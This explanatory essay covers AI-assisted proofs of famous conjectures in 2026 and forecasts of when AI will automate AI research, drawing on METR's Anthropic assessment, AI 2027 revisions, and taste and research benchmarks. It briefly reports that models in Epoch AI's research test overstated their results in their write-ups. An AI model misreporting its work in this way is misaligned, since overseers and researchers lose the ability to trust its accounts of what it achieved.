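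Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question as evidence. People rarely ask about such a short window unless they have a reason. If someone is ten times as likely to ask when a proof is imminent or already exists, being asked should raise the probability from 0.8% to about 7%.

After November 20, some forecasters may have overreacted. A real-money market implied a chance of more than 50% that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low, but that the market's new 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high. The experts were calmer. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Varun Kanade, a computer scientist at Oxford, said P versus NP would still need new methods. Aaronson raised his confidence that P and NP are different from 95% to 96%, but refused to guess whether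 a proof would come the next day or in a year.

### Were the people who got it right lucky?

A regular commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet another reader that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. After the announcement, the commenter wrote "I told you *so hard*" and called the result "very predictable", but did not explain how to predict it. The prediction was bold and correct, but hundreds of people post predictions on such blogs, and only those who were right tend to mention it later.

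Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in April 2025 that AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics within a year. This forecast was close, since GPT-5.5 Pro's work for Gowers in May 2026 was nearly good enough for a doctorate. But Schmidt also expected AI to replace the vast majority of programmers within the same year, and it did not. He presented both forecasts as the view of the AI industry, so the one about mathematics may have come close more because of general optimism than because of any insight into the subject.

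Tao and Aaronson gave no dates, but others could check their reasons. Tao was following the work on the Navier–Stokes equations and saw that AI tools were speeding up a promising approach. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of that any more, because AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Both extrapolated from results a few weeks old. This worked better than relying on how long a problem had been open, which was the main reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take decades.

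The quasi-Riemann result, combined with hundreds of other results from the same release, was good evidence that the tools had changed. Alone, it could not rule out another long stall, since mathematicians have often come partway to a famous theorem and then got stuck for a century. But those earlier stalls happened with the old tools. The AI researchers whose median forecast for a long-unsolved problem was 2054 had answered in 2024, before any of these results.

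### What the proofs leave undone

On November 20, Tao ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. People could read the proof about frictionless fluids and follow the broad strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

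Tao had discussed this problem in the summer, in his public lecture "Mathematics in the age of AI" at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He expected mathematics to move "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". He wanted the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, which includes checking and explaining them. He thought the most valuable part was the step in which a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. A few months later, the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in a form that nobody could read.

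In September Tao had also described how a quick solution can do harm. Nobody needs the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem to forecast the weather. The problem's value lay largely in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it, and an unreadable solution could remove the incentive to develop those methods without supplying them. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, makes a related argument in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He writes that proofs were always a proxy for understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why someone would think of each idea.

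AI is also already helping to explain the proof. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three companies' models to write a 265-page guide to it. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not fully prove any of them. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because its explanations give too much space to trivial steps and too little to interesting ones. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader class of functions, though the result relies on three published theorems that it had not yet formalized. People using AI could apparently build on the proof before anyone understood all of it.

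The 2026 results are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose good problems. Riemann, Valiant and other mathematicians had posed the famous questions decades or centuries earlier, and their colleagues had agreed that the questions were important. The August attempt is a small exception, because Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but picked out a lesser result along the way that was worth writing up. Human researchers often rely on this modest kind of judgment.

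AI had not built a major new theory either. The Riemann proof uses so much existing work that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". People had created the theories it uses, although Claude needed invention to combine them in a way that nobody had thought of. Alpöge thinks the proof's difficulty is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. AI's ability to supply those concepts is harder to test than its ability to prove theorems, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a definition is fruitful.

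## Forecasts of automated AI research and their evidence

Claude supplied much of the Riemann proof, but a person had chosen the problem and a computer could check the answer. Researchers who try to improve AI systems usually have to choose their own questions, and no program can confirm their conclusions. Some forecasters nevertheless expect AI to take over this work soon. On November 10, 2026, ten days before the Riemann announcement, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project predicted that AI would probably do so in 2027.

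### What would count as automation

The group has published dates for two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so people could still be useful after AI reaches either milestone. Suppose a company's AI makes ten discoveries a month alone, its human team makes nine alone, and the two together make fifteen. The AI would qualify as a superhuman researcher, but the company would lose a third of its discoveries if it fired the people.

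Scoring these forecasts will be harder than scoring a forecast about a theorem. No company is likely to face such a choice, so someone will have to estimate what it would have chosen. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they will remain untested if governments or companies do.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do whole occupations better and more cheaply than people, and gives AI researcher as one example. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by about 2136 in the 2016 round, 2164 in the 2022 round and 2116 in the 2023 round. These dates are only an upper limit on when respondents who answered consistently expected AI research to be automatable.

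Others have forecast the speed of progress instead of a milestone. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey about effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, previously worked at OpenAI.

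The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but many readers took it as the median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. His co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. A forecaster's median can be much later than the year they think most likely, because the probabilities of all the later years add up.

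In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51, so the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

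The 65% combines very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The average also depends on the method of calculation. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median of those predictions is 84%. With more data, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% by August.

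The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Uplift matters more than the average because the events in the scenario's second half all depend on it. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, which suggests that the models had become useful to customers, though not necessarily to researchers.

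### The revisions of 2026

The group's forecasts for an automated coder moved earlier twice in 2026:

| When made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him, and he decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. A threefold difference is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this judgment alone moved the date about six months earlier.

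No one knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. In August the group therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. In the simplest version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI.

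Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall median, which also reflected other evidence, was six months earlier.

The result depends heavily on the starting value, which people disagree about:

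| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study published in February | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. But employees of an AI company may overestimate how much its product helps them. The August forecasts were accordingly wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

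### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence so far. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, analyzing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment for it.

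METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. This lower figure may be because the index understates Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

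It is even harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) was not responsible, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, a method that people had developed.

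The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later had doubts about them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers experimental compute a likely cause of the acceleration. This is the computing power researchers use for trials before they train a final model. A company that gives its researchers twice as many chips for experiments can learn faster even if AI contributes nothing, so ruling out training compute as the cause does not rule out experimental compute.

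Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The 80% figure is therefore a guess by people who saw good evidence. It has some value, but nobody else can check their reasoning.

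### How the November forecast reached 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. One can get this number by taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The same calculation with the estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives only 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32.

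They estimated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By their own figures, the speed-up in February had been far behind the scenario. Either AI's usefulness to researchers grew extremely quickly in nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

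| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much extra uplift each further point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
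| A simple model of self-reinforcing software progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. METR's report was also the biggest reason the authors changed their minds. If it overestimates AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

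The full model had done badly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the probability that progress would be sped up by a factor of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. A simplified calculation shows why this speed-up seemed unlikely. If coding is half of researchers' work, and labor and computing power contribute equally to progress, then doubling coding speed multiplies research labor by √2, or about 1.4, and progress by the square root of that, about 1.2. To speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 through coding alone, AI would have to speed up coding about eightfold.

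In July, METR (2026) had analyzed an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. Again assuming that coding is half the work, it calculated that research labor had become 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Every economic model it tried gave more than 2x. But these calculations assume that each line of code is as useful and concise as before AI, and models often write long code. Much of the surprise in November therefore came from a disagreement over whether coding was twice or eight times as fast.

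Lifland and colleagues explored several possible faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. In the typical run that produced a speed-up of 1.7, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The simple extrapolation of research taste usually starts from a lower level, which is one reason it gives a later date than the full model's February 2027.

They could also have put more trust in the model and less in the new estimate. Suppose a true AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 would have made METR five times as likely to report a doubling as a lower speed-up would. By Bayes' rule, a prior probability of 4% then rises to only about 17%. The forecasters gave the estimate far more weight than this. That is defensible, since METR had seen private data and the model relied on many guesses, but it makes the 2027 forecast depend heavily on METR's judgment.

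The forecast that predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this further step. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

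Even if the ratings are right, extrapolating them is difficult. If the share keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% in late 2027. Odds were the better scale for FrontierMath scores, and if the odds for this share keep growing at their current rate, it will reach 90% in early 2027. Reaching 90% would not necessarily mean that AI is a superhuman researcher, because the remaining 10% could include the decisions that matter most. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

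Surveys of employees are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

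People also report different gains from AI tools depending on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who can write a minor analysis in an hour instead of a day will write more of them, but most will be worth less than the work that previously seemed worth spending a day on.

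In November, METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher depend on research taste as well as coding ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this taste by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. Each participant, either a model or a human expert, received a problem, such as selecting training data, and a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The participant described an experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The participant then chose the next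 experiment. The same agent did the coding for everyone, so better programmers had no advantage.

The test had eight problems, and at least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each one. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

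The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert has a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, while a model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and 1.05 after 40. The model matched the expert's final score in half the time, so its efficiency is 2x, but its final score is only 5% higher.

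Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and they designed their problems to have quick feedback and easily verified results. By contrast, a researcher at an AI company may have to wait weeks for one expensive experiment and have no score that measures whether the result was worth having.

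Models have done worse when the task was to judge or propose research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models often matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

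Both tests reward models for agreeing with people, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points. TasteVal avoids this by scoring the experiments' results, but it covers only problems that people have already chosen and defined.

### Attempts at whole research projects

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method, which is closer to what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do. Epoch asked the models to find something as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

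Both models' write-ups overstated the results. In a real laboratory, someone would have to repeat the work to find out which claims were true, even if the models' ideas were better. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had knowledge of the human method, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of their improvement came from that knowledge and how much from ability. The same problem will affect any test built on a published discovery once new models have trained on that discovery.

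One method is a small sample, and inventing it may have been unusually hard. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because AI that writes code and runs experiments can make a company's researchers much faster even if it rarely has a good new idea. But then the forecast for 2027 requires AI to acquire a skill that it mostly lacked in this test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on complete research projects. The agents were given two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had worked on the questions then reviewed the two results and rejected both.

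Those authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they had also spent months on their own approaches and may have been hard to persuade of another. The failure is weak evidence about 2027, because there were only two projects and newer models have since overtaken the agents used. But in these projects, the agents' ability to finish the engineering was a poor indicator of the quality of the research. Experts had to spend time assessing that quality because no program could check it the way Lean checked the Riemann proof.

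## How far the record carries over to capabilities research

Forecasters of automated mathematics were often wrong by large factors, so the people who now expect automated AI research in 2027 may be too. A simple correction is to measure the old errors and adjust the new forecasts by the same amount, but the corrected dates range from one that has already passed to 2042.

### Correcting a forecast by past errors

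One way to compare forecasts with outcomes is to divide the time forecasters expected an event to take by the time it took. A ratio above 1 means the event came sooner than forecast. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median superforecaster expected IMO gold in about 2035, 13 years away. It came in three years, so the ratio is 13/3, or about 4.3.

Dividing a new forecast's expected wait by the ratio corrects the forecast. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That was a wait of about 28 months, which divided by 4.3 gives six and a half months, or early 2027.

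| Source of the ratio | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on a long-unsolved problem, 2024 | 29 years | 2 years | 14.5 | October 2026 |
| Superforecasters on IMO gold, 2022 | 13 years | 3 years | 4.3 | Early 2027 |
| Experts on IMO gold, 2022 | 8 years | 3 years | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| Simon and Newell, if the four-color theorem counts | 10 years | 19 years | 0.53 | Early 2031 |
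| Simon and Newell, if the Robbins theorem is the first that counts | 10 years | 39 years | 0.26 | 2035 |
| Simon and Newell, if the theorem must be famous and the computer must find the proof | 10 years | 69 years | 0.14 | 2042 |

The longest corrected wait is 100 times the shortest. One of the corrected forecasts has already failed, because October 2026 passed without a superhuman AI researcher.

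Even the ratios for a single event could easily have been different. One more point in July 2024 would have given Google DeepMind's systems a gold-medal score, though not under contest conditions, and the ratios would have been 6.5 and 4. Luck also mattered in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that a system had solved. If the contest had included two problems like the sixth, gold might have come a year later, with ratios of about 3.3 and 2.

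*AI 2027* is the closest precedent in subject matter, and it suggests later dates. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, 28 months of forecast progress would take 37 months, which would delay the arrival of the superhuman researcher to September 2029. But that pace is an average, and the AI Futures Project interprets METR's report as showing that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario by November.

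### Why early forecasts became late ones

Simon and Newell expected success too soon and most recent forecasters expected it too late, but this doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters changed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when AI would match human thinking. They reduced each prediction to a single date and found that people favored dates 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

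Suppose someone always answers "20 years". If they say this in 1957 about a computer proving a famous theorem, the ratio of predicted to actual time is 20/69, or about 0.3, and their forecast is far too early. If they say it again in 2024, the ratio is 20/2, or 10, and their forecast is far too late. For a forecaster like this, the ratio depends entirely on how close the event was, which someone correcting a new forecast doesn't know.

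The habit is weaker than the study first suggested. Armstrong and Sotala had also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. As a result, some people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Sotala (2016) blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 36% were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working on general AI but only 27% among other AI researchers.

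AI researchers show a similar habit in surveys. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys on the same 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay. He found no consistent bias in the 2016 forecasts, which placed six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 round, nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the rounds, so the expected wait shrank by three years instead of six.

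The mathematical milestones were exceptions. The median forecast for when AI would match the best Putnam contestants was 2051 in the 2016 survey round and 2027 in the 2022 round. If AI reached that level in 2026, the forecast wait was 3.5 times the actual wait in the first round and 1.25 times in the second. The correction implied by this question therefore depends heavily on which round is used.

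### Which errors get counted

The ratio of predicted to actual wait can be calculated only for events that have happened, which biases recent ratios upwards. Imagine a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a median wait of ten years for each of 100 independent events, all of which have a constant chance of happening each year. After two years, about 13 of them will have happened. Each of those 13 has a ratio of at least 5, because it took at most two years. The other 87 have no ratio yet. Someone who looked only at those 13 would conclude that the forecaster was badly biased.

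The tournament is better evidence because its organizers chose the questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. On its four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Recent forecasters underestimated AI, but probably by less than the ratios suggest.

People also collect errors that support a point. Todd found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades "the loudest public predictions", gives the opposite impression. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about IMO gold came true. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The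 Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists predictions that failed or are still open but has no category for those that came true, so nobody can use it to calculate how often forecasters are wrong. It also includes the 1970 prediction that Minsky denied making.

Hindsight makes it easy to find a method that would have worked. The forum post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* extrapolates from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It assumes that models could handle 20-minute tasks nine months before the contest and that this length doubled every three months, reaching 160 minutes by the contest. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold looks likely. But the author chose the three-month doubling time because mathematics is easy to verify. The four-month doubling time that the post gives for AI research tasks yields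 only 95 minutes. One reader objected that "was predictable" is a suspicious phrase when nobody had made the prediction.

The recent errors also share a cause. The three ratios above 1 come from two events, both of which followed from training language models to reason, so they count as fewer than three independent errors. Better forecasting in general might not have prevented them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, however, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", though some experts disagree that there is a problem.

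Some forecasters have already corrected their errors. Todd says he had stopped averaging the old and new trends by the end of 2025 and started reading benchmark scores on a better scale, and that his forecasts then improved. In November, after seeing METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman researcher to 2027. Dividing the new wait by 2.7 would therefore correct part of the same error a second time.

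Correcting a forecast for technical errors would also leave its political assumptions uncorrected. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not (Nardo, 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*). Whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 depends partly on whether a government or company slows the work, and the history of theorem proving provides almost no evidence about that.

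### The case that the record carries over

A forecaster can reject every ratio and still think that the success in mathematics makes automated AI research more likely. Yudkowsky's version of this argument, which Mowshowitz quotes, has roughly three steps:

1. The methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.
2. People can definitely test whether a change makes an AI better.
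3. Therefore the same methods should make AI very good at improving AI.

He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium is not weapons-grade, but the process that made it may be able to enrich it further. With earlier results, people could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. He argues that this result is different because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance.

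That makes the proof good evidence of ability in mathematics. It is weaker evidence for step 1, because a method can work on every hard theorem and still depend on a feature that all theorems share. The prose solutions at the 2025 IMO offer only limited support for step 1, because contest problems are easy to grade.

Szegedy made a similar extrapolation between fields, and it succeeded. In 2020 he noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do so at theorem proving by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke because he had only two data points, and that the prediction now looks conservative. However, a program can check the result in all three fields. Szegedy's success therefore supports carrying the record over to other tasks with an exact test that takes little effort to run,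 and these make up only part of AI research.

The argument also draws on failed objections. Many people thought AI could solve problems like those in its training data but would lack the creativity for new ones. In July 2025 Litt said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Willison (2025) reproduces Litt's list of likely obstacles to AI doing mathematical research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt noted that many of these also keep AI from doing other jobs.

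The proof weakens doubts about only some of the items on his list. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude had to keep a very long argument consistent and contribute ideas that surprised an expert. A forecaster who doubts automated AI research because models cannot plan or be original should now be less confident. But the rewards were unusually clear, since Lean could reject any wrong step, so an objection about unclear rewards in AI research is about as strong as before.

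The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will eventually surpass people at all cognitive tasks, if it can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. The possibility is hard to dismiss, but "eventually" could mean 2027 or 2060, and the forecasts for automated research disagree mostly about dates.

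Armstrong and Sotala thought people could forecast "grind", the results of steady work and money, much better than insight. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close because the problem was so old. In 2026, however, years of grind on training and computing power produced a system that could supply mathematical insights. If grind also produces insights in AI research, extrapolating from steady trends is more reasonable than it would have seemed in 2012. Epoch AI's October test is a reason for doubt, since models without knowledge of a recent training method achieved at most 15% of its gain.

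### How AI research differs from proving theorems

Experiments take computing power and time. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's attempts succeeds, whether the attempt is a proof or a research idea. If a checker takes one second per proof, checking 1,000 proofs takes about 17 minutes. TasteVal allows 40 hours on one chip for each problem. If testing each idea takes that long, testing 1,000 ideas takes 40,000 chip-hours.

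A large AI company can finish that in two days by running 1,000 chips at once. Many improvements also take less computing power to test. A faster way to multiply matrices, for instance, needs only a short run to time it. And an AI with better research taste needs fewer attempts, which is what TasteVal found in the newest models. Computing power is a serious obstacle mainly for ideas that researchers can only test on a very large model, where a single run may take weeks and use much of the company's supply.

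Benchmark scores also vary between identical training runs, so one good score is weak evidence of an improvement. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point from run to run, and a new method raises the average by one point. For that improvement to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about eight runs with the new method and eight without it. For an improvement of half a point, the total rises from 16 runs to 64. Noise doesn't prevent automation, since an AI can do these calculations as well as a person can, but the extra runs slow an AI researcher down, and Claude had no such delay in its work in Lean.

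Researchers save computing power by testing ideas on small models, and the results can mislead them. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the errors under method A and 30% under method B:

| Computing power | Errors with method A | Errors with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 |
| 10 | 80 | 91 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 45 |

If method A works better than method B in small models but worse in large ones, a researcher who tests only at the smallest size will choose the wrong method for a large model. The usual reply is that researchers can test at two sizes and notice that B improves faster, and that people make progress under the same limits, so an AI only has to handle them better than people do. This reply is good as long as the trend continues, but it is weaker when an AI searches through thousands of ideas for the best small-scale score, because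 many of the winners will exploit some peculiarity of the test. A proof checker leaves far less room for this kind of mistake.

Open-endedness is a separate obstacle. Alpöge and Claude knew what they had to prove, but a researcher at an AI company has to decide whether to work on training data, memory or something nobody has thought of, and may learn only months later whether the choice was good. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks without expecting automation soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI describes his disagreement with Lifland as partly about how much can be learned from benchmarks.

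The reply is that much of capabilities research has a stable goal, such as making a model predict text better with the same computing power. People set that goal years ago, and an AI could pursue it without choosing a new one. This would be enough to speed up research considerably, but not enough for a superhuman AI researcher, which has to do better than a team that includes people with good judgment about what to pursue.

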